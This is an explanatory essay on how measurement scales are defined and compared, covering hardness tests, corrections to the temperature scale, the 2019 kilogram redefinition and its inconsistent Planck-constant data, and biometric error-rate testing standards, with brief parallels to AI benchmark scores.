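Brinell and Vickers numbers are traditionally the force in kilograms divided by the curved or sloping area of the dent in square millimetres. If a force of 3,000 kg on a 10 mm ball leaves a dent 4 mm wide, the curved area is 13.1 square millimetres and the Brinell number is 229. In the Rockwell C test, the machine first applies a light force to seat the cone and set the zero for depth. It then applies a much larger force, returns to the light one and records how much deeper the cone now sits. The Rockwell number is 100 minus one point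 for every 0.002 mm of extra depth, so 0.08 mm gives 60. The subtraction is a convention that gives harder metals higher numbers. Rockwell scales with other letters use different forces and, in some cases, a ball.

No single curve converts Brinell numbers to Rockwell numbers for every metal, whereas one formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Such a curve would exist if all these tests measured one underlying quantity and each number rose steadily with it. But a dent depends on several properties, including how easily the metal gives way, how much it stiffens as it deforms and how far it springs back when the force is removed. A ball and a cone deform the metal by different amounts, and springback affects a dent's depth more than its width, so two metals can have the same Brinell number but different Rockwell numbers.

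The conversion standards reflect this. According to ANSI, the American standard, ASTM E140, has separate tables for nickel alloys, cartridge brass and austenitic stainless steel, a type that stiffens a lot as it deforms. The stainless steel table covers only plate that the manufacturer has softened by heating. The standard's scope, as reproduced in the GlobalSpec catalogue, states that all converted values are approximate and advises users to convert only when they cannot carry out the test they need. The listing for the British edition of ISO's conversion standard, BSI's *Metallic materials. Conversion of hardness values* (2013), also names particular groups of materials, including tool steels, aluminium alloys and copper.

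Metallurgists have still improved the individual tests. Researchers at NIST have studied how errors in the force, the shape of the indenter and the speed of loading affect results. They have also worked on defining the true edge of a Brinell dent, because the rim is rounded and two people can measure different widths for the same dent. Their modelling helped lead the American standards body ASTM to specify tungsten carbide for the ball in Rockwell tests. Work like this makes laboratories' results agree more closely without bringing them closer to a true hardness that exists apart from the tests.

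### When successive correction works

Temperature is the best example of adopting an imperfect scale and improving it later. The improvement shows in the melting point of gold, whose thermodynamic value BIPM currently estimates at 1,064.22 °C, with a standard uncertainty of 0.02 °C.

| Scale | Value assigned to the gold point | Difference from the current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 and 1948 | 1,063 °C | about 1.2 °C too low |
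| 1968 | 1,064.43 °C | about 0.2 °C too high |
| 1990 | 1,064.18 °C | about 0.04 °C too low |

Physicists could make such corrections because thermodynamic temperature appears in several laws of physics. It governs the pressure of a gas, the speed of sound in it and the radiation from a hot body, so they could compare methods with different sources of error. An acoustic thermometer, for example, does not need the accurate pressure measurement that is the hardest part of traditional gas thermometry. The assigned values also stayed fixed between revisions, so researchers in different countries and decades could measure deviations from the same scale, and later researchers could convert earlier results.

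The main objection is that instruments can agree because they share a fault. Chang makes this point about a dispute over furnace temperatures. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated them from how much clay pieces shrank, and later critics preferred methods that gave much lower values. In a passage quoted by NYU, Chang says each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

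Something similar happened in modern thermometry. Gas sticks to the walls of a thermometer's bulb and comes off when the bulb gets hot, which raises the pressure and makes the temperature seem higher than it is. This effect, called sorption, pushed different laboratories' results in the same direction. Guildner and Edsinger (1976), in *Deviation of International Practical Temperatures from Thermodynamic Temperatures in the Temperature Range*, cleaned their bulb by baking it in a vacuum at 750 °C and got lower temperatures than most earlier experimenters. They put the boiling point of water 0.025 °C below its official value of 100 °C. According to Schooley (1990), in *NBS/NIST Gas Thermometry From 0 to 660 °C*, the 1968 scale's error was at least twice what its designers had estimated throughout the range Guildner and Edsinger tested.

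Physicists had already found a sign of the problem without using a gas thermometer. *Spectroradiometric Determination of the Freezing Temperature of Gold* describes a 1971 experiment in which Blevin and Brown, in Australia, measured the total radiation from a body at the gold point. Using the official temperature, they got a value 0.1% too low for a constant that theory predicts precisely. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a temperature error of about 0.025%, or 0.3 °C, would explain the result. The 1990 scale lowered the gold point by 0.25 °C.

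However, the correction for sorption had errors of its own. Guildner and Edsinger discovered after their measurements that the top of their bulb was made of a different alloy from the rest. When Edsinger and Schooley repeated the work with a new bulb, the results differed by about 0.03 °C at 457 °C, slightly more than the combined uncertainties. Three studies that measured radiation at higher temperatures had already used the original result near 457 °C as their starting point, so they could not be used to check it independently. In BIPM's *Working Group 4 Report to CCT* (2008), thermometry experts judged that the uncertainties claimed for the earlier results were unreliable even at lower temperatures. The 1990 scale had put the boiling point of water close to Guildner and Edsinger's value. On current estimates, the scale's figure was 0.010 °C too low, while the figure it replaced was 0.016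 °C too high.

The same report describes a more worrying case, in which agreement seems to have kept a contrary result out of the literature. Two of the gas thermometry experiments behind ITS-90, by Kemp's group and by Steur and Durieux, used similar gold-plated copper bulbs. The German physicist Weber later got a value at 90 kelvins that was 0.008 °C lower than theirs. His data "were not officially published because of the apparent conflict" with other results, though an institute report included them in 1991. Acoustic measurements later agreed surprisingly well with Weber and suggested that ITS-90 was off by almost 0.01 °C near 150 kelvins. The working group considered whether the gold plating had caused the discrepancy, but calculated that its effect was too small.

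Thermometrists eventually found these errors, which were too small to matter to most people, by changing the apparatus or using a different physical principle. Repeating the same kind of experiment would probably have produced more agreement on the wrong value. Successive correction therefore needs independent methods and people who publish results that disagree with the accepted ones.

Engineers can't correct a hardness scale in this way, because the test procedure defines the quantity. If every Brinell machine followed the procedure and gave a higher number than before, there would be no true Brinell hardness to show that they were wrong. Engineers can still check whether the number predicts something they care about, such as how fast a part wears out. If it doesn't predict well, they have a reason to choose a different test, but they still don't know what the old test should have read.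 The same applies to other quantities defined by a procedure, including AI benchmark scores.

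## Comparing laboratories that disagree: the kilogram

When a quantity is defined independently of any one procedure, several laboratories can measure the same object and see how far apart their results are. Metrologists do this routinely, and they have formulas for calculating how far each laboratory's result is from the rest. They relied on these formulas when they replaced the metal kilogram. The committee in charge had said in advance how closely the laboratories should agree, and their results didn't agree that closely.

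### The arithmetic of a comparison

Several laboratories weigh the same object. Each reports a result x and a standard uncertainty u. If errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within u of the result about 68% of the time and within 2u about 95% of the time. The organizers then calculate:

weight of each laboratory: w = 1/u²

reference value: X = Σwx / Σw, with uncertainty U = 1/√Σw

deviation of each laboratory: d = x − X, with uncertainty √(u² − U²)

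chi-squared: χ² = Σ(d/u)²

The reference value is a weighted mean, in which a laboratory that claims half the uncertainty of another gets four times the weight. The formula for the uncertainty of a laboratory's deviation from the reference value has a minus sign because the laboratory's result is included in the mean and is therefore positively correlated with it. For a laboratory left out of the mean, the sign is a plus.

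Chi-squared compares the scatter of the results with the uncertainties the laboratories claimed. If those claims are right, it should be close to the number of laboratories minus one. For three laboratories, it would exceed 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time, so a higher figure suggests that something is wrong.

In the invented example below, laboratories A, B and C weigh the same 1 kg cylinder, and C gets a noticeably higher result. Figures are in micrograms (µg), and ranges are 95% ranges. C's reading is the same in both cases, but C claims an uncertainty of 20 µg in the first and 5 µg in the second.

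| | Result, above 1 kg | Deviation if C claims 20 | Deviation if C claims 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (uncertainty 10) | 0 | −10 ± 15 | −30 ± 18 |
| B (uncertainty 10) | 12 | +2 ± 15 | −18 ± 18 |
| C | 42 | +32 ± 38 | +12 ± 6 |
| Reference value | – | 10 ± 13 | 30 ± 8 |
| Chi-squared | – | 3.6 | 18.0 |

In the first case C has a ninth of the total weight, and the results pass the test. In the second it has two-thirds, which moves the reference value from 10 to 30. Chi-squared is now three times the limit, so the organizers know that a laboratory has made a mistake or claimed too small an uncertainty, but they can't tell which one from the formulas. Going by the deviations alone, they would probably suspect A, even though A's work is the same in both cases.

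One common fix is to multiply every uncertainty by the same factor. A factor of 3 reduces chi-squared to 2, as expected for three laboratories, but the reference value stays at 30 because the relative weights don't change. A plain average gives 18 whatever uncertainties the laboratories claim, but it ignores real differences in quality. A proper fix would require finding C's mistake.

A laboratory could also guarantee that it passes by claiming a very large uncertainty, but it would have to publish that figure, where customers can see it.

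### The 1999 arrangement

An exporter's calibration certificate is of little use if the importing country does not accept it. On 14 October 1999, directors of national metrology institutes began signing an agreement to recognize each other's standards and certificates. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises the BIPM, had drawn it up. *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (CIPM, 1999) describes the agreement as a technical arrangement, not a treaty, with no binding effect in national or international law. Institutes from 38 member states signed at first, along with two international organizations. By 2021 the agreement covered 258 institutes, according to *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (BIPM, 2021).

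The arrangement is based on "key comparisons", which test the main techniques in each field of measurement. Each comparison normally produces a reference value and, for every participant, a "degree of equivalence", meaning its deviation from that value and the 95% uncertainty of the deviation. The signatories agree to recognize these published figures. They do not have to agree first on how large a deviation is acceptable, so a laboratory with a large deviation can stay in the system, with that deviation visible to everyone. According to the text, a reference value is also "not necessarily the best" approximation to the true unit.

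BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the rules. One institute writes a protocol, which must describe how the organizers will calculate the reference value. The protocol also lists the main sources of uncertainty each participant has to evaluate. Participants do not have to use the same method, since the aim is to compare the standards they maintain. Laboratories generally may not withdraw, but one that considers its result unrepresentative can take part in a follow-up comparison. If a committee decides for technical reasons that no reference value makes sense, it may publish just the differences between pairs of laboratories.

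### Two ways to weigh a kilogram

Until May 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of the International Prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder kept at the BIPM. *The New Kilogram Definition and its Implications for High-Precision Mass Tolerance Classes* explains that the prototype's mass had drifted relative to that of its official copies. To avoid wear, the BIPM rarely used the prototype and calibrated other countries' standards with working copies. When it compared the working copies with the prototype again in 2014, it found its working unit of mass was off by 35 µg. *A summary of the Planck constant measurements using a watt balance* (2015) notes that certificates issued after 2000 needed correcting.

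Metrologists planned to redefine the kilogram by giving an exact value to the Planck constant, h, which sets the scale of quantum effects. The unit of h is kg·m²/s, so once the metre and the second are defined, fixing h also fixes the kilogram. But laboratories first had to measure h in terms of the old kilogram, accurately enough that the switch wouldn't noticeably change anyone's weights. They had two ways to measure it.

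The Kibble balance, formerly called the watt balance, has a coil of wire hanging in a magnetic field. In the first step, the experimenter runs a current I through the coil until the magnetic force holds up a mass m against gravity g:

mg = BL × I

BL combines the strength of the field and the length of the wire, and is very hard to measure directly. In the second step the experimenter moves the same coil through the field at speed v, which generates a voltage V = BL × v. Dividing one equation by the other removes BL:

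mgv = VI

*A precise instrument to determine the Planck constant, and the future kilogram* (Haddad, Seifert and colleagues, 2016) describes the left side as mechanical power and the right side as electrical power. Two quantum effects let the experimenter express the voltage and current in terms of h and the electron's charge, which cancels out, leaving h.

The second method counts atoms. Researchers grow a crystal of almost pure silicon-28 and polish it into a sphere about 94 mm across. They measure its volume V with lasers and the spacing of its atoms with X-rays. Silicon atoms form a repeating cube of side a that contains eight atoms, so:

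number of atoms = 8V / a³

Researchers multiply the number of atoms by the mass of one atom, which other experiments relate precisely to h, to get the mass of the sphere. They also have to correct for other isotopes, flaws in the crystal and the thin layer of oxide on its surface. *Precision measurements of the Planck and Avogadro constants* (2013) reviews both methods.

Before the switch, experimenters used each method to calculate h from a known mass, and since then they have used it to calculate mass from h. The methods have little in common, so a mistake in measuring the coil's speed will not affect the result from the silicon sphere.

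### Conditions set in advance

The Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), in which the national institutes advise the CIPM on mass, set conditions for the change. The version that CCM (2013) adopted had four:

1. At least three independent experiments, covering both methods, "yield consistent values" of h with uncertainties of at most 50 parts per billion.
2. At least one of them has an uncertainty of at most 20 parts per billion.
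3. The laboratories have compared their mass standards as directly as possible with the International Prototype.
4. They have tested the procedures for realizing the new kilogram and passing it on to users.

One part per billion of a kilogram is one microgram. An earlier version of the conditions required consistency at the 95% confidence level, but the 2013 version did not specify which test the values had to pass.

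*Progress on accurate measurement of the Planck constant* (2014) put the 2011 silicon result about 30 parts per billion below the latest value from the Kibble balance at Canada's National Research Council (NRC) and about 53 parts per billion above the latest value from NIST's. The two Kibble balances therefore differed by about 83 parts per billion. *Model uncertainty and reference value of the Planck constant* (2016) analysed the data with two different statistical models and found the measurements inconsistent under both.

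NIST's results show that a careful laboratory can badly understate its uncertainty. In 2007 it published a value with a stated uncertainty of 36 parts per billion, but that value was 187 parts per billion below the one metrologists finally adopted. Its 2014 value, from the same balance, was 54 below. When another delegate asked at a 2017 meeting what had been wrong with the balance, NIST's representative could only speculate that the fault was in the electronics.

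NIST had meanwhile built a new balance. Its first result, in 2016, had an uncertainty of 34 parts per billion. *Measurement of the Planck constant* (2017) describes how the team reduced this to 13. They made more than 10,000 weighings and used masses of up to 2 kg to see how the weighing current disturbed the magnet. They also varied the speed of the coil to check for leaking current. The new value was still 33 parts per billion below the one finally adopted, a gap two and a half times its stated uncertainty.

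### The vote on inconsistent data

By the time the CCM met in May 2017, the best results had easily met the limits on uncertainty.

| Result | Method | Stated uncertainty, parts per billion | Compared with the value adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC (Canada) | Kibble balance | 9 | Close |
| Avogadro project, new crystal | Silicon sphere | 12 | Higher |
| NIST (United States) | Kibble balance | 13 | Lower |
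| NMIJ (Japan) | Silicon sphere | 24 | Close |

Most of these figures come from the *Report on the Meeting of the CODATA Task Group on Fundamental Constants* (Wood and Pachucki, 2017). The task group recommends values for the constants of physics. The odd silicon result came from a new crystal made for Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), and nobody could yet explain why it was high.

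Smaller uncertainties had made the disagreement harder to dismiss. CCM's *Report of the 16th meeting* (2017) records that Nielsen, of the Danish institute DFM, told delegates the full set of results failed the chi-squared test, with a probability of about 2% that chance alone would produce that much scatter. For the three most clearly independent results (NRC, NIST and the new crystal), the probability was 0.15%. The data passed when the new crystal's result was left out, but the German and Japanese institutes trusted that result more than the older silicon ones.

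Increasing the uncertainties did not fully solve the problem either. To make the three independent results consistent, Nielsen had to multiply their uncertainties by 2.55. That raised the smallest uncertainty from 9 to 23 parts per billion, above the second condition's limit of 20. With all the results included, a factor of 1.53 was enough, and two of the uncertainties stayed under the limit. Nielsen concluded that the first two conditions were not strictly met without an adjustment, but that the laboratories had met them "in spirit".

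PTB disagreed. Its delegate, Härtig, said the conditions had not been met and proposed a four-year delay. Härtig pointed out that the recommended value of h had moved since 1998 by the equivalent of 200 µg in a kilogram, and saw no reason to think it had stopped moving. Possolo, a statistician at NIST, replied that the measurements published since 1979 had oscillated but showed no significant drift. Others spoke of "dark uncertainty", meaning errors that no laboratory had identified but that must exist to explain the scatter in the results. Fixing h would not remove these errors but would make them an uncertainty in every laboratory's kilogram.

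A trial comparison of five laboratories had gone well, but Nielsen suggested that the participants had in effect known the results in advance. Steele of NRC rejected this and described how rigorously NRC had produced its data.

Steele also proposed the compromise that the committee adopted. The redefinition would go ahead on schedule, but until their results agreed, laboratories would issue kilograms based on a shared "consensus value" rather than on their own experiments alone. This was a concession for NRC, which had taken up its Kibble balance to realize the kilogram independently. Härtig still preferred to wait but joined the group that drafted the recommendation.

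The recommendation that CCM (2017) approved lists the 2013 conditions as met, but in its version of the first condition the three experiments "yield values" of h, without the word "consistent". The committee acknowledged in a separate clause that the most recent results "do not pass the standard chi-squared test of consistency". It therefore loosened its own condition after seeing the data. But it left a clear record of doing so, and the written conditions had given PTB something definite to object to. If the members had agreed only to wait until the data were good enough, the failure would have been much easier to overlook.

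In September 2017 the constants group widened the uncertainty of its recommended value for the Planck constant, h, from 6 to 10 parts per billion to allow for the scatter among the measurements. The value was 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, with the digits chosen so that the old prototype would still weigh 1 kg. The General Conference on Weights and Measures approved the new definition in November 2018, and it took effect on 20 May 2019 (Wang 2020, *New SI and precision measurements*). From that day h was exact, and the mass of the old prototype had an uncertainty of 10 µg.

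### The consensus value

Three key comparisons of kilograms have followed. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest, in which ten laboratories each used their own experiment to find the mass of one or two 1 kg standards. Six used Kibble balances, one, in China, used a variant called a joule balance, and three used silicon spheres. The laboratories sent the standards to the BIPM, which weighed them against each other in March and April 2025.

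*Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) lists the results of all three comparisons. The table gives the reference and consensus values relative to the old prototype.

| Comparison | Laboratories | Highest minus lowest result | NRC minus PTB | Reference value | Consensus value adopted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 94 µg | 37 µg | −18.8 µg | −2 µg, from February 2021 |
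| 2021 | 9 | 94 µg | 50 µg | −15.2 µg | −7 µg, from March 2023 |
| 2024 | 10 | 61 µg | 28 µg | −10.7 µg | −12 µg, from March 2026 |

The 2024 results passed the consistency test, with a chi-squared of 5.5 against a limit of 16.9. More than half of the 5.5 came from NRC, whose deviation of 20.2 µg was slightly larger than its 95% uncertainty of 19.8 µg.

Passing the test is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. The 2021 results also pass by the same formula, at about 9 against a limit of 15.5. Yet NRC and PTB, the two laboratories claiming the smallest uncertainties, differed by almost three times the combined uncertainty of their results. Several other laboratories stated uncertainties of 40 µg or more. Such results are unlikely to fail, and each one raises the limit for the whole group.

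PTB later found a mistake that explains part of the gap. It uses X-rays to measure the oxide on its spheres, and the software that analysed the spectra had overestimated the background signal and so underestimated the oxygen. Correcting this added about 14 µg to the mass of the surface layers. Older data suggest that the same fault had affected PTB's results in 2019 and 2021. PTB's two standards have also given results that differ by 14 to 24 µg in all three comparisons, and it has looked for the cause without success. One of China's two standards differed from the other by 195 µg. Nobody could find the reason, and the organizers and the Chinese institute agreed to leave that standard out.

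The committee sets the consensus value partly by calculation and partly by judgment. The average of the three reference values was −14.9 µg, but the rules allow the committee to limit any change to 5 µg to keep the unit stable for users, and it chose −12 µg. The calculated uncertainty of the average was 4.7 µg, but the committee keeps the official uncertainty at 20 µg, which it considers typical of a mature experiment. The fixed points of the temperature scale are a similar compromise.

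This arrangement puts the best laboratories at a disadvantage. NRC reports an uncertainty of about 12 µg for its own kilogram, but has to pass on a kilogram with an uncertainty of 20 µg. The arrangement will last until the CCM judges that the laboratories agree well enough. One of its criteria is that at least five experiments give consistent results in two consecutive comparisons.

### Why agreement was possible

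The laboratories could exchange metal weights. The BIPM compared these to within about 1.5 µg, so differences of 30 µg had to come from the laboratories' own experiments. Each laboratory had also published a list of its sources of uncertainty, which it and its rivals could search for mistakes. Comparing results from the two methods could reveal errors shared by all the balances or all the spheres. This check was less complete because the ten laboratories were not fully independent. The Taiwanese laboratory took the core volume and atomic spacing of its sphere from PTB and measured only the sphere's surface.

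It also helped that nobody stood to make money from a slightly heavier kilogram. The institutes had their reputations at stake, and PTB worried about industrial users. Its president, Ullrich, noted that a discrepancy of 70 µg between laboratories was close to the 83 µg that mattered for calibrating the most accurate class of commercial weights. But each institute only had to adjust its mass scale by a few micrograms to adopt the consensus value, so in terms of the earlier payoff table, it lost almost nothing by switching. Such a solution is possible even where money is at stake. One delegate mentioned that natural gas laboratories with discrepant results already apply corrections to bring them into line.

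The method is harder to use when the measurement procedure defines the quantity, as it does for hardness. At the same 2017 meeting, the CCM's hardness group reported that a Rockwell comparison had stalled and had to be restarted. The group had also downgraded a Brinell comparison to a pilot study because the laboratories' measurements of the dents varied so much. The hardness laboratories had no counterpart to the silicon sphere, and AI testers would usually lack one too.

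## Standardizing the test and leaving the pass mark open: biometric accuracy

Laboratories measuring the kilogram could send each other metal weights and compare their results. Software testers have no physical object to exchange, but they can run rival programs on the same data. Testers of biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints, irises or voices, did this and eventually agreed on an international standard for measuring errors. The standard leaves open how many errors are acceptable.

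### Why "accuracy" was disputed

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and gives the pair a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the program reports a match. Verification compares a person with one stored photograph, as when someone unlocks a phone. Identification searches a database, as when police look for a suspect.

A vendor testing its own product could choose the photographs, the people and the threshold, then advertise a single accuracy figure. Other testers were not much more consistent. In *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, Mansfield and Wayman (2002) reviewed two decades of published tests and found contradictory protocols, sometimes from the same organization.

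Even the names of the errors conflicted. When a system wrongly matched someone to another person's record, specialists in door access called it a "false acceptance", while specialists in large databases often called it a "false rejection". The names differed because the systems were checking opposite claims. Someone at a door claims to be on the list, so a wrong match leads the system to accept a false claim. Someone applying for a benefit claims not to be in the database already, so a wrong match leads it to reject a true one.

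Mansfield and Wayman avoided the problem by defining errors for a single comparison, whatever the person is claiming:

false match rate = wrong matches ÷ all comparisons between different people

false non-match rate = missed matches ÷ all comparisons of a person with themselves

These definitions still let the tester choose which pairs of different people to compare. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) cites a US government study of a leading commercial algorithm. When the researchers paired people of the same age, sex and race, the false match rate was about a hundred times higher than when they paired people at random. The choice of pairs is therefore part of the measurand, and a report that gives a false match rate without describing the pairs is incomplete.

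### Trading one error for the other

The table shows an invented face recognition system at four thresholds.

| Threshold | False non-match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 70 | 3% | 0.001% |

Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but turns away more legitimate users. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the system recognizes 99.8% of legitimate users, or that it wrongly matches only one impostor in 100,000, but no threshold achieves both. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the first part of the 19795 series, therefore requires testers to report the false non-match rate together with the false match rate at the same threshold.

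Testers usually draw the relationship as an "error trade-off curve", with the false match rate on the horizontal axis and the false non-match rate on the vertical one. Each large step on either axis is a tenfold change. The curve falls from threshold 70 at the upper left, where there are few false matches and many missed ones, through 60 and 50 to 40 at the lower right. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. A better algorithm has a curve closer to the bottom left corner, where both errors are rare.

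Two systems' curves can also cross. Suppose a second system misses 0.1% of legitimate users when the false match rate is 1%, but 5% of them when it is 0.001%. It does better than the first system at loose settings and worse at strict ones, so neither is simply more accurate. Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, says in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that nobody can state an algorithm's accuracy as a single percentage.

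People have still tried to summarize accuracy in one number. A common choice was the "equal error rate", the value at the threshold where both error rates are the same. For the invented system it lies between 0.2% and 0.5%, but at that threshold the system would let far too many impostors through a border gate. The 2021 standard deprecates such figures. A tester who still wants one overall number must base it on something relevant to the system's use, such as how serious each kind of error is, and explain the calculation.

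### How many trials a claim needs

A test with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably possible:

p ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of 3", a tester who sees no errors in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is 1% or less, because a system with a 1% error rate would get through 300 trials without a mistake only about 5% of the time.

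Under the rule, it takes many comparisons to prove a low false match rate. A vendor that claims one false match in 100,000 needs 300,000 comparisons without an error. If each person can be used in only one comparison, that takes 600,000 people. Comparing everyone with everyone else takes only 776 people, who form 300,700 pairs. But those comparisons are not independent, because each person appears in 775 of them. Researchers call people who are unusually good at matching others "wolves", and people whose records often produce false matches "lambs". A group of 776 might contain several wolves or none. ISO/IEC still consider full cross-comparison more efficient, because the extra pairs reduce the uncertainty even though they overlap.

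Once a test produces errors, testers can use the "rule of 30". After at least 30 errors, they can put the true rate between 0.7 and 1.3 times the observed rate, with 90% confidence. For example, a tester who sees 30 missed matches in 3,000 independent trials can be 90% confident that the true rate is between 0.7% and 1.3%. Mansfield and Wayman warn that both rules are too optimistic for biometrics, because a tester learns less from ten trials on each of 100 people than from one trial on each of 1,000.

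The standard explains all this in an annex but makes reporting an estimated uncertainty optional. In a key comparison of kilogram measurements, by contrast, every laboratory must report its uncertainty to take part.

### From FERET to continuous testing

In the mid-1990s a US Department of Defense programme called FERET began testing rival face recognition algorithms on the same collection of photographs. NIST followed it with the Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2000, 2002 and 2006 (Howard, Laird and colleagues, *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, 2022). The test later became continuous, and in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), an early report from that version, NIST promised updates whenever new algorithms or photographs arrived.

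Developers send NIST their algorithm, packaged to fit an interface that NIST specifies. NIST runs it on photographs of people whose identities it knows, taken from visa applications, police bookings and border crossings, and publishes the error rates. Ngan (2021), of NIST, describes a related test of software that rates image quality as free, "black-box" (the testers look only at the software's output) and "sequestered" (developers never see the test images). Developers therefore cannot train on the test images or leave out the difficult ones, and NIST can set every algorithm's threshold to give the same false match rate. A developer can still submit several versions and promote the best, so the results may slightly overstate that version's accuracy. Some testers of AI models also keep their questions secret so that developers cannot train on them.

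Britain contributed the written method. Mansfield, of the National Physical Laboratory, and Wayman, of San Jose State University, issued their first guidance in February 2000, drawing heavily on two NIST documents. They then took part in a trial of seven commercial products using six biometric technologies, and it exposed gaps in the guidance. The 2002 version incorporated lessons from the trial and many comments from others in the field. It concentrated on principles that apply to all tests rather than prescribing one exact protocol, because devices, users and purposes vary too much.

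ISO and IEC published the first edition of their standard in 2006 and the second in 2021. The current text uses the same basic error rates as the British guidance, the same kinds of test, and the same worked examples for the rules of 3 and 30. By the time national bodies voted on the standard, testers had already used, argued about and corrected much of it.

The standard also closes some loopholes. A system can reduce its matching errors by refusing blurred photographs or people with worn fingerprints, because those cases are then never compared. Testers must therefore report how often the system failed to enrol someone or to capture a usable sample. If they don't know, they must say so. They must also describe the people tested, the environment, the thresholds and any cases they excluded.

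By March 2026 NIST's verification test covered more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. On pairs of border-crossing photographs, the algorithm in 112th place missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million. Under the rule of 3, a test would need at least three million independent comparisons to support a false match rate that low, even if it found no false matches. Most vendors could not run a test that large, but a government agency with millions of photographs could.

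### Technology, scenario and operational tests

An algorithm that does well on stored photographs may still fail at an airport gate where the sun shines into the camera. The standard distinguishes three kinds of test, which differ in how much the tester controls and how closely the test resembles actual use.

| | Technology test | Scenario test | Operational test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | Algorithms, on stored samples | Complete systems, in a model of the intended setting | An installed system, with its real users |
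| Control of people and setting | None during the test, since the samples already exist | High | Little or none |
| Knowledge of who each person is | Good, apart from labelling errors | Good | Often uncertain |
| Repeatability | Full, on the same samples | Partial | Poor |

NIST's continuous test is a technology test. Its main strength is that every algorithm is tested on the same data, but someone has to choose that data. Mansfield and Wayman recommend samples that are neither too hard nor too easy for the algorithms (the "Three Bears" rule). If the samples are too easy, every algorithm scores near 100% and the test cannot rank them.

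Scenario tests can capture the effects of people's behaviour. Mansfield and Wayman warn that bored volunteers may become careless or start to experiment. The standard advises testers not to tell volunteers when the system is comparing them with someone else's record, because they might act differently. Scenario tests also show what happens when users get several tries. At threshold 70, the invented system wrongly rejects 3% of legitimate users on one attempt. If failures were independent, it would reject 0.0027% of them after three attempts, while an impostor's chance of being accepted would roughly triple. But failures are not independent, because someone with a new beard may fail every time. Testers therefore need to measure errors over whole transactions instead of calculating them from single comparisons.

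Some critics quoted by Grother and colleagues say that NIST's results "don't translate to everyday scenarios" because its photographs are too good. Grother and colleagues reply that one of their collections consists of hurried border photographs that fall short of the usual standards, and that many government systems use high-quality portraits. But they used no surveillance video or images from the internet, so their results are little evidence of how accurate a search would be if police used a frame from a shop's security camera. They advise anyone who runs a face recognition system to test their own algorithm on their own images.

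### Spoofing and the worst case

The false match rate describes impostors who present their own face or finger. The 2021 standard explicitly excludes people who try to fool the system, for instance by holding up a photograph. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers these "presentation attacks". Under it, testers calculate the proportion of attempts that the system mistakes for a real person for each type of attack, and the headline figure is the highest of these rates. Invented results show why the standard uses the highest rate.

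| Attack | Attempts | Successes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Replayed video | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All attacks together | 1,120 | 10 | 0.9% |

A vendor could push the combined rate below 0.9% by adding more printed photographs to the test, since they are cheap and never work, but the worst-case rate would stay at 40%. The worst-case rate is also closer to what a buyer needs to know, because a competent attacker will look for the method that works.

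This measure has limits too. Testers can find the worst case only among the attacks they thought to try, so a new kind of attack can make an old result obsolete. Testers also tend to run few trials of expensive attacks. If none of the 20 masks had worked, the true success rate could still have been as high as 14%.

### Who sets the pass mark

The standards specify how to measure errors but set no limit on how many a system may make. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is and how often impostors appear.

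Suppose a gym and a payment app both use the invented system from the first table. Each gets 100,000 legitimate attempts a year and loses £1 for every legitimate user it turns away. The gym gets 100 impostors and loses £10 for each one it admits, while the app gets 1,000 and loses £1,000 for each.

| Threshold | Gym's yearly cost | App's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | £210 | £10,200 |
| 50 | £501 | £1,500 |
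| 60 | £1,200 | £1,300 |
| 70 | £3,000 | £3,010 |

The gym should choose 40 and the app 60, though they have the same software and the same test results. A police search has different requirements. If police compared one photograph with a database of a million strangers at threshold 70, they would get about ten false matches, assuming the program treats the search as a million separate comparisons. In NIST's announcement of the 2019 results, Grother contrasts the inconvenience of a phone that won't unlock with a false match in a database search, which puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

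Pass marks therefore come from buyers, regulators and certifiers. One certifier is the FIDO Alliance, an industry consortium that promotes alternatives to passwords. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021) bases testing on several parts of ISO/IEC 19795 and adds the consortium's own requirements for certification. The 2020 edition also lists the spoofing standard and ISO's biometric vocabulary. It mentions that FIDO had supplied an annex on mobile devices for one of the ISO documents, so the certifier helped write the method it relies on.

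This division of labour lets a certifier change its requirements without revising the international standard. The revision history in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) shows that the consortium added tests with deepfake video in August 2023. In April 2024 it added a second certification programme, for checking identity remotely by face, alongside the original one for biometric components in login devices. The two programmes share a set of testing procedures, but each has some requirements of its own.

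### Differences between demographic groups

A system can meet its overall target and still make far more errors for some groups than for others. Howard and colleagues note that in the summer of 2020 the American press reported three wrongful arrests involving face recognition, all of African American men.

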